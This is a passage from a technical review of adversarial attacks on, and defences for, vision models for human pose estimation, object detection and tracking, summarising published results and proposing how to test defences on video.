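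When a picture may contain several people, the model also has to determine how many there are. Top-down systems first detect each person and then estimate a pose inside each box. Bottom-up systems find all the keypoints in the picture and then group them into people.

With a perturbation budget of 8 and ten attack steps, a bottom-up system kept less than 1% of its average precision. It reported 119 people per image, up from two before the attack, because its heatmaps filled with false peaks. A top-down system kept 7%, although Shah and colleagues attacked only its person detector. They left a joint attack on the detector and the pose estimator to future work, because the step that crops and resizes each person blocks the gradient.

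They also checked whether attacked heatmaps look abnormal, since a simple alarm could then detect the attack. The bumps moved but kept almost the same shape, so the researchers concluded that this check would be unreliable.

The only defences they tried were smoothing and flipping the image. Smoothing helped, but they give no figures. A perturbation that cut a model's score to 5–10% of its original value left it at 70–75% once the image was flipped. Perturbations designed to work on any image were just as harmful after flipping. None of the attacks accounted for either defence, and an attacker who expected flipping could optimise for both orientations.

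### AdvMix and corrupted images

The name of AdvMix, a training method from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, suggests a defence against attacks. Its purpose is to help pose estimators cope with ordinary corruption such as blur, noise and snow. For each training image I, it does the following:

1. Make two altered copies, A and B. One method hides parts of the picture, and another applies a random combination of standard image changes.
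2. Have a second network, the generator, choose three weights for every pixel and blend the original with the two copies.
3. Train the pose estimator to find the keypoints in the blended image, while training the generator to make the pose estimator's loss as large as possible.
4. Penalise the pose estimator if its heatmaps for the original image differ from those of a fixed copy trained only on clean images. This protects clean accuracy.

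The blended image is

I_mix = M₀ ⊙ I + M₁ ⊙ A + M₂ ⊙ B

where the three weights at each pixel add up to 1. If D is the pose estimator, T the fixed copy and H the correct heatmaps, the pose estimator minimises

0.9 · ‖D(I_mix) − H‖² + 0.1 · ‖D(I) − T(I)‖²

The test applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. Without AdvMix, a widely used top-down model called HRNet-W32 scored 74.4 on clean COCO images and an average of 53.0 on corrupted ones. Brightness changes lowered its score only to 70.3, but zoom blur lowered it to 19.2. AdvMix raised the average score under corruption from 39.9 to 45.4 for bottom-up models, and by less for top-down models. Clean scores stayed the same or rose slightly, and the method adds no computation after training. Wang and colleagues excluded image alterations from training if they resembled the test corruptions, as contrast changes did, which makes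 the comparison fairer.

None of this shows that AdvMix protects against an attacker. The corruptions in the test do not adapt to the model, and the adversary in training is much weaker than PGD. If a pixel value is 120 in the original image and 100 and 0 in the two copies, the generator can only choose a value from 0 to 120, whereas PGD can move every value up or down independently. AdvMix might still offer some protection, but testing this would require attacking the trained model directly.

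The benchmark also helps interpret the 2019 attacks. The same corruptions reduced HRNet-W32's average precision on COCO by 29%, but its PCKh on MPII by only 11%. The datasets differ, but PCKh is also a lenient measure, because it accepts errors of up to half the length of the head. Shah and colleagues suspected that this leniency partly explained why they found pose estimation more robust than image segmentation.

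### Defences without a worst-case test

A limited search found no tests of adversarial training, purification or randomised smoothing on human pose estimation under a worst-case attack. The search did not cover these defences for object pose, and such work may exist in either area. The closest lead is a 2021 paper by Zhu and colleagues on adversarial training for facial landmark detection, which *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) cites.

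Adversarial training would need no redesign for pose estimation, but it could require too much computation. If a strong attack on pose needs 100 steps, each training step takes about 101 times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with 11 times for a ten-step attack. Single-step methods save time when training video classifiers, but for pose they would start from a weak attack, which can leave a model with three quarters of its score.

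Median smoothing looks easier to apply to a single skeleton than to bounding boxes, because a skeleton always has the same number of keypoints in the same order. The certified range for each keypoint would still have to be narrow enough to locate something as small as a wrist.

### A black-box attack on video

In September 2026, Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, introduced OKS Attack, which needs no gradients or confidence scores. The attacker only sees the skeleton that the model returns. For each frame, the attack does the following:

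1. Start from strong random noise, or from the noise used on the previous frame with a weight of 0.9.
2. Try 30 random changes to the noise that keep its overall size the same, and run the pose model on each.
3. Keep the change that makes the skeleton least similar to the one from the clean frame, and combine it with a small step in a perpendicular direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 15 times, limiting the change to each pixel value to 10 levels.

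If P_t is the skeleton from clean frame t and Q the skeleton from the attacked frame, the attacker minimises

0.9 · OKS(P_t, Q) + 0.1 · OKS(P_t−1, Q)

The second term also pushes the skeleton away from its position in the previous frame. Reusing the noise keeps the perturbation similar over time, but the objective does not reward natural movement in the false skeleton, so a consistency check might detect the attack. Mroczek and Kepski did not test a consistency check or any other defence.

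The attack may use 902 model queries per frame, or about 270,000 for ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second. That is feasible for someone with a copy of the system but would be conspicuous on a monitored online service.

Mroczek and Kepski tested four pose models on Penn Action, a dataset of sports videos. They then passed the resulting skeletons to PoseC3D, which recognises actions from keypoints alone. As a control, they used random noise with the same budget and number of queries as the attack. Accuracy is in percent.

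| Pose model | Fall in OKS | Action accuracy, clean | Random noise | OKS Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.3 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 69.9 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

For the ResNet-50 model, OKS fell from 0.74 to 0.60. The paper gives no distances in pixels, but if every keypoint had the same error relative to the tolerance for its type, that error would have risen from 0.78 to 1.0 times the tolerance. The real errors are less even, because the system sometimes lost the person completely. The average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3.

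These errors lowered PoseC3D's accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Random noise accounts for much of the loss with the YOLO-Pose models, including 4.3 of the 6.9 points for the M version. It accounts for only about one point with the other two. PoseC3D was not trained on Penn Action, so a recogniser trained on these videos might be affected differently. The videos whose action label changed also tended to have less accurate skeletons before the attack.

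ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are top-down models, so they depend on a separate person detector. When Mroczek and Kepski gave the models boxes from the clean frames, OKS fell by 0.054 instead of 0.132 for ResNet-50 and by 0.085 instead of 0.149 for MobileNetV2. Detector errors therefore caused roughly half of the damage, so a robust detector could be as valuable to a pose system as a robust keypoint model.

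The overall effect is modest compared with the near-total failures of 2019, but those attackers had the models' gradients, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are safer. The noise may also be noticeable. In a user study by Shah and colleagues, people had a 48% chance of seeing a perturbation with a budget of 8 and a 78% chance at 16.

### From the pose of an aircraft to limits on its keypoints

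Formal verification has made more progress on the pose of objects than of people. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) verifies a system that estimates the position and orientation of a parked aircraft. A network finds 23 keypoints in an overhead photograph, and a standard geometric method called perspective-n-point calculates the pose from these keypoints and the aircraft's known shape.

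An operator cares about errors in the pose, while a verifier analyses the network's output. Luo and colleagues connect the two as follows:

1. Set the largest acceptable pose error. Their basic setting allows 10 degrees around each axis, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third.
2. Use a linear approximation to work out which combinations of keypoint errors keep the pose within those limits.
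3. Give each keypoint its own horizontal and vertical limit, chosen so that the pose stays acceptable even if all the keypoints reach their limits at once.
4. Divide each heatmap into cells that match these limits, and treat each cell as a class. A verifier built for classifiers can then check that the correct cell always wins.

The perturbations also differ from those in an attack. The verifier covers every blend of an original photograph with a few altered versions, such as ones with a vehicle or person added. Other tests changed the brightness by up to 2 levels or the contrast by up to 1%.

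The smaller network had about 657,000 parameters and took images of 64 × 64 pixels. With four altered photographs, Luo and colleagues verified 55% of cases when the added objects were away from the aircraft and 28% when they overlapped it. Allowing pose errors 50% larger raised these rates to 86% and 50%. With the looser limits, they also verified a ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters and images of 256 × 256 pixels in about 94% of cases, but the only alterations were 3 × 3 pixel squares, and verification took between 5 and 26 minutes per image on average.

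The linear step makes the pose guarantee approximate, and the method also assumes that the heatmaps are symmetrical around their peaks. In a sampling test at the basic setting, 99.9% of the keypoint errors at the edge of the permitted limits gave an acceptable pose. In the reverse test, only about 3 in 100,000 acceptable pose errors kept every keypoint within its separate limits.

### Checking all the keypoints together

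Separate limits are so strict because they don't account for errors that cancel out. Luo and Liu illustrate this with a 3 × 3 image and two keypoints, one in the centre and one in the top left corner. Movements down or right count as positive, and movements up or left count as negative. The result is acceptable if the four errors, two for each keypoint, add up to between −1 and 1.

The method with separate limits lets the first keypoint move one pixel left or right and allows no other movement.

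| First keypoint | Second keypoint | Sum | Joint check | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel right | no error | 1 | accepts | accept |
| one pixel up | one pixel right | 0 | accepts | reject |
| one down, one right | no error | 2 | rejects | reject |

Of the 81 possible combinations of positions, 30 satisfy the rule, but the separate limits accept only three of those 30. With 23 keypoints, errors can cancel out in far more ways, so the loss can be much greater.

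The joint method calculates a set that is certain to contain every heatmap the network could produce for the permitted images. It then uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to look for heatmaps in that set whose peaks break the joint rule. If there are none, the keypoints are certain to obey the rule. If there are any, the result is inconclusive, because the set may include heatmaps that the network cannot produce.

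Luo and Liu compared both methods on the smaller aircraft network. The table shows the percentage of cases verified with four altered photographs. A tolerance of 1 is the 2024 work's basic setting. "Sampled" is the share of cases in which all 100 random blends passed, so it is an upper limit on what a verifier could prove.

| Tolerance | Away from aircraft: separate | Joint | Sampled | Overlapping aircraft: separate | Joint | Sampled |
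|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 31.0 | 51.6 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98.0 | 100 | 0 | 46.8 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 62.1 | 99.5 | 0 | 20.9 | 89.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.2 | 90.7 | 0 | 1.9 | 67.9 |

The joint check is a large improvement, and it still verifies some cases at tolerances where separate limits verify none. At the strictest setting, which allows errors of 1 degree and 0.4 to 2 metres, it verifies few cases even though most pass the random tests. For brightness changes of up to 2 levels, it verifies 99% of cases at the basic tolerance. The limits on the keypoints still come from the linear approximation, so the proof is strict for the keypoints but not for the pose.

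These certificates cover far less than an attacker can do. Blending one photograph with four altered versions gives the attacker only four numbers to choose, whereas a norm-bounded attack on a 64 × 64 colour image can change 12,288 values independently. The certificates also cover an added vehicle only at the positions shown in the chosen photographs, either at full strength or faded.

Human pose in video is harder to verify. An aircraft is rigid, so an operator can turn a limit on its pose error into limits on its keypoints, but a person's joints move independently, so no single pose error can set those limits. The aircraft verification also applies only to images with exactly one aircraft, which avoids the need for a detector like the person detector that Mroczek and Kepski found so vulnerable. HRNet's 256 × 192-pixel input images contain 12 times as many values as those of the smaller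 aircraft network. The joint check took about 36 seconds per image at the basic tolerance when the added objects were away from the aircraft, and nearly four minutes when they overlapped it. At those speeds, checking ten seconds of video frame by frame would take between 3 and 19 hours and would not verify how the keypoints move between frames.

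## Which defences have been tested on which tasks, and what the missing tests must show

All eight kinds of defence in the table below have a published test on detectors that take single images. On pose estimators that take video, only consistency checks have one. Each mark gives the strongest kind of test that any defence of that kind had faced by December 2026, whether or not the defence survived it:

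- Adaptive: someone attacked the defended model with an attack that took the defence into account. Where the defence is the model itself, as in adversarial training, a gradient attack with full access qualifies.
- Proof: a certificate covers every attack within its budget.
- Weaker: the attacks ignored the defence, or ignored part of what it relies on.
- None found: a targeted search turned up no published test.
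- Not searched: no test is known, but no targeted search covered the cell.

| | Video classification | Detection, single images | Detection and tracking, video | Pose, single images | Pose, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adaptive | Adaptive | None found | Not searched | Not searched |
| Robust backbone | Not searched | Adaptive | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
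| Purification | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive (one object) | Weaker | Not searched |
| Randomised smoothing | Proof | Proof | None found | Not searched | Not searched |
| Lipschitz limits | Not searched | Adaptive | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Patch defences | Not searched | Adaptive | Weaker | Not searched | Not searched |
| Consistency checks | Weaker | Adaptive | Adaptive | Not searched | Weaker |
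| Formal verification | Proof | Proof | Not searched | Proof (aircraft) | Not searched |

Some of these marks overstate the evidence. Purification of single images for detectors is marked as tested against an adaptive attack, although that attack did no more damage than the ordinary one. The proof listed for smoothed video classifiers is for standard smoothing, which Joshi and colleagues ran as a baseline. It is listed instead of the proof for their own method, which has a flaw. The two "weaker" marks for consistency checks rest mainly on AdvIT, which was tested against an adaptive attack that changed only the current frame, although the defence also uses earlier frames. For pose estimation in single images, the only purification anyone is known to have tried is smoothing and flipping the image.

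The targeted searches of a preprint server covered defences for multi-object trackers, defences for video object detectors, and randomised smoothing of trackers. The limited search on human pose estimation mentioned earlier did not cover object pose, so the pose cells can't be marked "none found".

### What turned up for video detection and tracking

The best test of purification in this column is on trackers that follow a single object, which the user marks with a box in the first frame. In *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) placed a small purifier in front of SiamRPN++, a tracker that compares a picture of the target with a search region in each new frame. They left the tracker unchanged and trained the purifier on single-step attacks that raised the tracker's classification and localisation losses together.

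The table shows their results on OTB100, a set of 100 test videos. The success score measures how well the predicted and true boxes overlap. The attack, CSA, uses a trained network to perturb both the target picture and the search region.

| | Clean | CSA, ignoring the purifier | CSA, retrained against the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0.695 | 0.324 | – |
| With purifier | 0.644 | 0.559 | 0.403 |

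The purifier recovered 63% of the lost score against the original attack but only 21% once the attack took the purifier into account. Optimising a perturbation for each frame directly might reduce that recovery further. Another of Wu and colleagues' adaptive attacks was weaker than its ordinary version, leaving a score of 0.627 instead of 0.618. They explain that this attack reuses an old perturbation whenever the tracker's overlap stays above a threshold.

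Defences for multi-object trackers have had only weaker tests. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five trackers that carry a learned vector for each object from frame to frame, in place of a Kalman filter, and tried colour changes, blur and random noise as defences. Their main score, HOTA, reflects both how well a tracker finds objects and how well it keeps track of each one's identity. On the MOT17 pedestrian videos, one attack cut the HOTA of a tracker called MeMOTR from 67.4 to 41.4, and adding noise raised it to 63.4. A different attack cut the HOTA of the MOTR tracker from 58.6 to 45.9, and noise raised it only to 46.4. They did not redesign the attacks to withstand these defences, so the recovery on MeMOTR is weak evidence of protection. The result on MOTR is solid evidence that noise fails against that attack, because an attacker who planned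 for the noise could do at least as well.

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested Themis, a defence against adversarial patches, on videos of people in T-shirts printed with an adversarial pattern. The YOLOv2-based detectors found the person less than 5% of the time without Themis and more than 93.8% of the time with it. Processing only some of the frames lowered that rate by less than 5 points. The videos came from an earlier study of the attack, so nobody had designed the pattern to beat Themis.

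*SkeleVision* (2022), which does not fit any row of the table, trains a person tracker to also predict keypoints, in the hope that the extra task makes the shared features more robust. It tests the tracker against an attack that could work in the physical world.

The search found no smoothed trackers, only work on a related task, predicting where people will walk. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) guarantees limits on the predicted positions, and *TrajRS* (2026) certifies that a predicted path stays within a safety distance of the true one. These models take past positions as input instead of pixels, so the proofs don't have to cover a detector or the step that links boxes into tracks.

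### What an empty cell means

An empty cell means there is no evidence on whether the defence works for that task, not that someone tried it and it failed. It gives a developer no more reason to rule out the defence than to rely on it.

Existing tests are also easy to miss, and three searches may not have found them all. Even specialists seem to overlook some. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described their work as the first on defending object trackers, but *SkeleVision* had appeared two years earlier and cites an even earlier tracking defence, which learns the patterns of perturbations and removes them.

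Surveys give an incomplete picture of which defences have been tested. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cover only classification and detection, so their survey would not include pose defences. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists four attacks on multi-object trackers but no defences for those trackers. It cites over 500 papers but chooses them selectively, so it may omit defences that exist. Four of the nine defences it lists for object detectors deal with fog, haze or poor visibility, so even a long list of defences may include few that were tested against an attacker.

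### Why so many cells are empty

Computation is the most obvious reason. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey, names training time as a significant limitation of adversarial training for detectors. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), which introduced class-wise training, used faster training methods because the standard one took too much computation. Both papers concern single images, and video takes far more computation. Bouzidi and colleagues' attack took about three seconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, so attacking every frame of a ten-second clip would take 15 minutes. Adversarial training would have to repeat the attack throughout training.

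*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. Using fewer noisy copies saves time, but the defender must then accept a higher risk of either issuing a false certificate or missing a true one.

VCR-Bench now offers a common test for video classifiers, but the searches for this report found no equivalent for defended trackers or video object detectors. Existing datasets can be hard to use for such tests when their labels are not public. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) omits the MOSE videos from its timing analysis because the correct answers for each frame of the validation set are not public.

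There is no agreed attack either. Classifiers have AutoAttack, which runs on almost any of them unchanged. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* used generic attacks on its 61 detectors because attacks designed for detectors would have needed adapting to individual architectures. Its purpose was to rank models, and a moderately strong attack may be enough for that. Testing a defence requires an estimate of its worst-case performance, so somebody has to build an attack that can provide one before the test can start.

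### A budget for the clip as well as the frame

A budget for video has to state how much each frame may change and how many frames the attacker may touch:

‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε for every frame t, with δₜ ≠ 0 in at most k frames

Reports on tests of video defences should also state whether the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each frame. In a ten-second clip of 640 × 480 colour video at 30 frames per second, an attacker who can do this has about 276 million values to set, compared with 0.9 million if the same perturbation is repeated on every frame.

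The simpler attack can still sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Shen and colleagues studied video object segmentation, in which a user marks an object in the first frame and a model outlines it throughout the rest of the video. They computed one pattern in advance, with a budget (ε) of 10/255, and added it to every frame of every video. On the DAVIS17 videos, the score of SAM3, a large general-purpose segmentation model, fell from 92.2 to 8.4. The score averages how well the outline's area and edge match the correct ones. With a budget of 4/255 the score was 55.6, so results at one budget are a poor guide to results at another.

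The attacker's choice of frames also matters. When Shen and colleagues added the pattern to only the first frame, the score was still just 23.3, because the model keeps that frame in memory for the whole video. An evaluator who attacks one random frame could miss this weakness. The attacker should be free to choose the frames, and the evaluator should report results for several values of k, the number of frames changed, such as one frame, a tenth of the clip and all of it.

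The attack budget should also include the length of the clip. Bouzidi and colleagues state that their digital attack changes one frame, and in their example the tracker begins to recover 15 frames later. This is hard to reconcile with a 26-point fall in HOTA over whole videos, unless they repeated the attack or scored short clips.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

Detectors, pose estimators and trackers include steps that select, delete or remember things, and ordinary gradients often stop there.

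NMS either keeps a box or deletes it, and a deleted box has no gradient. The attack therefore has to work on the candidate boxes before NMS, but the evaluator has to score the boxes that remain afterwards. The attack should include candidates that NMS currently deletes, because one of them may replace the correct box after a small change to the input.

Taking the peak of a heatmap also blocks the gradient. A suitable objective for keypoint i is the margin

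mᵢ = max hᵢ(p) − max hᵢ(q)

where hᵢ is the keypoint's heatmap, p runs over all positions within the allowed error and q over all positions outside it. The keypoint moves out of tolerance as soon as the margin falls below zero. The usual training loss lacks this property.

To attack a tracker, an attacker has to follow a perturbation's effect through several frames and choose an objective based on what the tracker stores. Bouzidi and colleagues built two such attacks. The flooding attack creates false objects that persist and use up the tracker's fixed number of places. The memory attack makes each object's stored vector unlike its vector in the previous frame, so the tracker no longer matches the object between frames. The table shows HOTA for two trackers on MOT20, a set of very crowded scenes. Daedalus is the older attack that floods NMS with boxes.

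| Attack | MOTRv2 | MeMOTR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 69.6 |
| Tracker hijacking | 58.3 | 57.2 |
| Daedalus | 29.3 | 62.5 |
| Flooding | 29.6 | 57.7 |
| Memory | 56.7 | 37.7 |

Tracker hijacking exploits a Kalman filter, which these trackers don't have, and it barely affects MOTRv2. An evaluator who ran only that attack would call the tracker robust. The memory attack is nearly as harmless to MOTRv2 but does the most damage to MeMOTR. Daedalus, an older attack, does slightly more harm to MOTRv2 than the attacks from Bouzidi and colleagues, who present theirs as clearly better. No single attack is enough, so the evaluator should run several and count a clip as a failure if any of them succeeds.

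Tests must also use an attack suited to the defence. One patch defence detects abrupt changes in texture, and Zheng and colleagues bypassed it by rewarding smoothness when they optimised the patch.

Three checks can expose a badly built attack, though passing them doesn't prove that the attack is strong. An adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the defence, a larger budget should never help the defender, and an unlimited budget should bring the score close to zero.

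### Separate scores for separate errors

For detection, an evaluator can sort every labelled object in every frame into one of four groups. An object is correct if a box with the right label overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5, mislabelled if only boxes with the wrong label overlap it that much, displaced if the best box with the right label has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, and missed otherwise. False detections need a separate count because they don't match any real object. APloc and CSR measure some of these errors, but neither isolates displaced boxes.

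Pose estimation errors need similar groups: missed people, falsely detected people, keypoints swapped between left and right, and displaced keypoints. For trackers, the evaluator also has to count identity changes. Checking only the boxes would have missed the harm done by the memory attack on MOT17, which slightly raised the detection component of MOTR's HOTA score, from 49.9 to 51.4, but lowered the identity component from 70.4 to 42.2.

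### How soon an attack works and how long it lasts

Averaging a model's score over frames hides when an attack lowers it, so Shen and colleagues defined three measures based on two sets of frames. A frame is valid if the model's score on it without an attack exceeds 0.3. A valid frame has collapsed if the attack reduces its score by at least half.

- Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame among the valid frames, divided by the number of valid frames. It is 1 if no frame collapses.
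- Coverage is the number of collapsed frames divided by the number of valid frames.
- Delayed coverage is the coverage from frame k onwards when the attack starts at frame k.

If a clip has 80 valid frames, the eighth is the first to collapse and 20 collapse in all, latency is 0.1 and coverage is 0.25. A defence should raise latency and lower coverage. These are the results for SAM3 on DAVIS17, where UAP-SAM2 is an earlier attack:

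| Attack | Score | Latency | Coverage | Delayed coverage, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2 | 55.4 | 52.5% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | 8.4 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 88.1% |

On average, the older attack takes effect about halfway through the video, which would give an operator some time to react. The newer one takes effect almost at once, and the model rarely recovers.

These measures need some changes before evaluators can use them to judge defences. Shen and colleagues compare attacks on the same model, so the valid frames stay the same. A defence that harms clean accuracy reduces the number of valid frames. Suppose an undefended model handles 90 frames of a clip and a defended one handles 60, of which 12 collapse under attack. Coverage is 20% (12 of 60), but the defended model works under attack in 48 of the original 90 frames, so 47% are lost. The evaluator should use the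 undefended model's valid frames for both models.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the failures are consecutive. Losing every fourth frame and losing the first quarter of the clip both give 25%, but a tracker can bridge the single-frame gaps and may delete the object during the long one. A test should report the longest run of failures and the recovery time, which is the number of frames between the end of the attack and the next correct output. Converted to seconds, both are easier to relate to a car's braking distance than coverage is.

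### Clean accuracy and speed

Every test of a defence should also report the defended model's score on clean video. Bouzidi and colleagues report no such score for their three defences, so it is unclear how the noise that helped MeMOTR would affect tracking when there is no attack. Averages can also hide the damage. On clean video, the tracking purifier of Wu and colleagues lowered success on OTB100 by 7%, but it lowered a measure that also counts lost targets by 30% on VOT2018.

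A defence is usable on live video only if it is fast enough. That purifier increased processing time from 9.4 to 14.7 milliseconds per frame, well within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. The fastest of the nine empirical patch defences that Zheng and colleagues timed took 44 milliseconds per image.

The three specifications below apply these requirements to combinations of defence and task with no known test. The pass marks are judgements, based where possible on what the same defence achieves elsewhere. Researchers should set the pass marks before running the experiment.

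### Purification before a video pose estimator

The system would consist of a video purifier such as FMVP, a person detector and a heatmap-based pose estimator. The Penn Action sports videos would suit the test, since Mroczek and Kepski have already attacked undefended pose models on them. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 in one, four or all 16 frames of a clip.

1. Attack the system without the purifier. If the pose score doesn't fall almost to zero when every frame is open to attack, improve the attack before going on.
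2. Attack the complete system, using the margin objective for keypoints and a second objective that hides the person from the detector. Use a smooth version of the cropping step while computing the attack, so that gradients can pass through it.
3. Take at least 100 steps, and at each step combine gradients from 20 draws of the purifier's noise. Run the purifier with as many denoising steps as the real defence uses.
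4. Repeat with narrower goals: moving one wrist, swapping left and right, and hiding one person.
5. Try each attacked clip ten times with new noise, and report both the average and the share of clips that fail at least once.

FMVP needs 1.44 seconds to purify a small clip. With 20 draws at each of 100 steps, purification alone would take 48 minutes per clip, or 80 hours for 100 clips. Computing the gradients would add to that, but one well-equipped laboratory could run the test.

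FMVP's best version corrects about a third of the clips under the strongest attack on video classifiers. The defence would count as transferring to pose estimation if the complete system kept at least a third of its clean pose score under its worst attack, the undefended system kept almost nothing, and purification lowered the clean score by no more than 5%. The clean score should include a strict threshold, such as an OKS of 0.75, because a purifier that redraws hands could pass a lenient one.

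That purifier would have failed to transfer if the system kept less than a tenth of its clean score, or if purification displaced so many keypoints on clean video that it did more harm than the attack. If the system kept between a tenth and a third, the defence would apply to pose but protect less. If it still located heads and hips correctly but not wrists, the protection would have transferred only for coarse posture.

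### Smoothing a multi-object tracker

Voting fails for trackers for the same reason as for detectors, and also because trackers assign identity numbers arbitrarily. The person labelled 3 in one noisy copy may be labelled 7 in the next. A defender can avoid this second problem by considering one object at a time, starting from a trusted box in the first frame.

1. Add Gaussian noise once to the whole clip, and run the complete tracker on it from the first frame.
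2. Find the track whose first box overlaps the trusted box most, and record its four edges in every later frame. If the track ends, fill in infinite values.
3. Repeat with new noise 1,000 times, and return the median of each edge in each frame.

For the certificate, a copy counts as good if, in every frame, all four edges are off by at most a tenth of the object's width or height. If more than half of the copies are good, every median edge is also within those limits, and the IoU in every frame is at least 0.8², or 0.64. *TrajRS* also turns a path into a yes-or-no question of this kind. Because there are only two answers, Cohen and colleagues' theorem for two labels applies directly. If p is a lower limit on the probability that a copy is good, the track is safe from any change to the clip with an ℓ2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

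The proof covers NMS, box matching and the tracker's memory because it treats them as one function of the noisy clip. It doesn't cover objects that enter later, since each would need its own trusted box. It also requires the true positions, so it can measure robustness on labelled videos but can't certify a live one.

This would be hard. With σ = 0.25 and all 1,000 copies good, the radius is about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence. The one-frame attack of Bouzidi and colleagues, with every value in a 640 × 480 frame changed by 8 levels, has a length of 30, almost 50 times the radius. A two-second clip would require 60,000 passes through the tracker, or 33 minutes at 30 passes per second, which is practical for an experiment but not for live use.

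On ImageNet, smoothed classifiers keep about 73% of their clean accuracy as certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Smoothing would have transferred to tracking if a similar share of a tracker's correct tracks could be certified at a radius of 0.5 for the whole clip, and if smoothing reduced the number of correct tracks on clean video by no more than a fifth. A stricter test would allow a change of 0.5 in each of the 60 frames, or 3.9 for the whole clip. With 1,000 noisy copies, this would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and no current tracker is likely to work on such images.

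A low certified share would not by itself show that the defence fails to transfer, because a proof can guarantee much less robustness than the defence actually has. Chiang and colleagues certified hardly any boxes, yet their direct attack did little damage. The evaluator should therefore also attack the smoothed tracker, using a perturbation of length 0.5 and gradients averaged over many noisy copies. If that attack broke most tracks, or if noise alone destroyed them, transfer would have failed. If few tracks had certificates and the attack failed, the result would be inconclusive. If the attack broke a certified track, that would point to a mistake in the proof or the code, or to the small risk of error that the confidence level allows.

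### Adversarial training of a video object detector

A video object detector combines features from neighbouring frames, which helps when the current frame is blurred. This also allows a new kind of attack, in which changing only the neighbouring frames may ruin the detections in the current one.

For single images, Zhang and Wang had to deal with losses that interact. Video adds the question of how the frames interact. A fair experiment would compare three detectors with the same backbone and training videos:

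- a video detector with ordinary training;
- a single-image detector with a robust backbone and adversarial training, run on each frame separately;
- a video detector with the same robust backbone, and adversarial training on windows of eight frames.

For the third detector, each training attack would change one, four or all eight frames, a number chosen at random, to raise the summed loss. The backbone's learning rate would be a tenth of the usual one, because faster fine-tuning can erase its robustness. A ten-step attack on eight frames takes about as much computation as 88 ordinary training steps on one frame, so free adversarial training is the realistic choice.

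The evaluator would then build new attacks on each trained detector, with a budget of 4/255 and steps small enough to do the most damage. Separate attacks should target labels, positions and objectness, and another should overload non-maximum suppression (NMS) with candidate boxes. The evaluator should run each attack on all the frames, on the current frame only, and on the neighbouring frames only. Because frames from one clip resemble each other, confidence intervals should treat each clip, not each frame, as one independent sample. The experiment should also include several training runs.

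Single-image detectors with robust backbones keep 52% to 62% of their clean mAP under the classification attack at this budget. Adversarial training would count as transferring if the third detector kept at least half its clean mAP under its worst attack. It would also have to do no worse than the frame-by-frame detector, both in mAP under attack and in its longest run of missed frames.

If the third detector's score fell to a few points, as it does without adversarial training, that would show that the defence does not transfer with that recipe. So would a detector that failed when only the neighbouring frames were attacked, since the frame-by-frame version is immune to such attacks. A developer would then be safer without the video features. If the third detector kept, say, 30% of its clean score, the short training or the small dataset might be responsible, and a longer run would be needed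 to find out. Poor clean accuracy would leave the same doubt, as it did in the early experiments on video classifiers.
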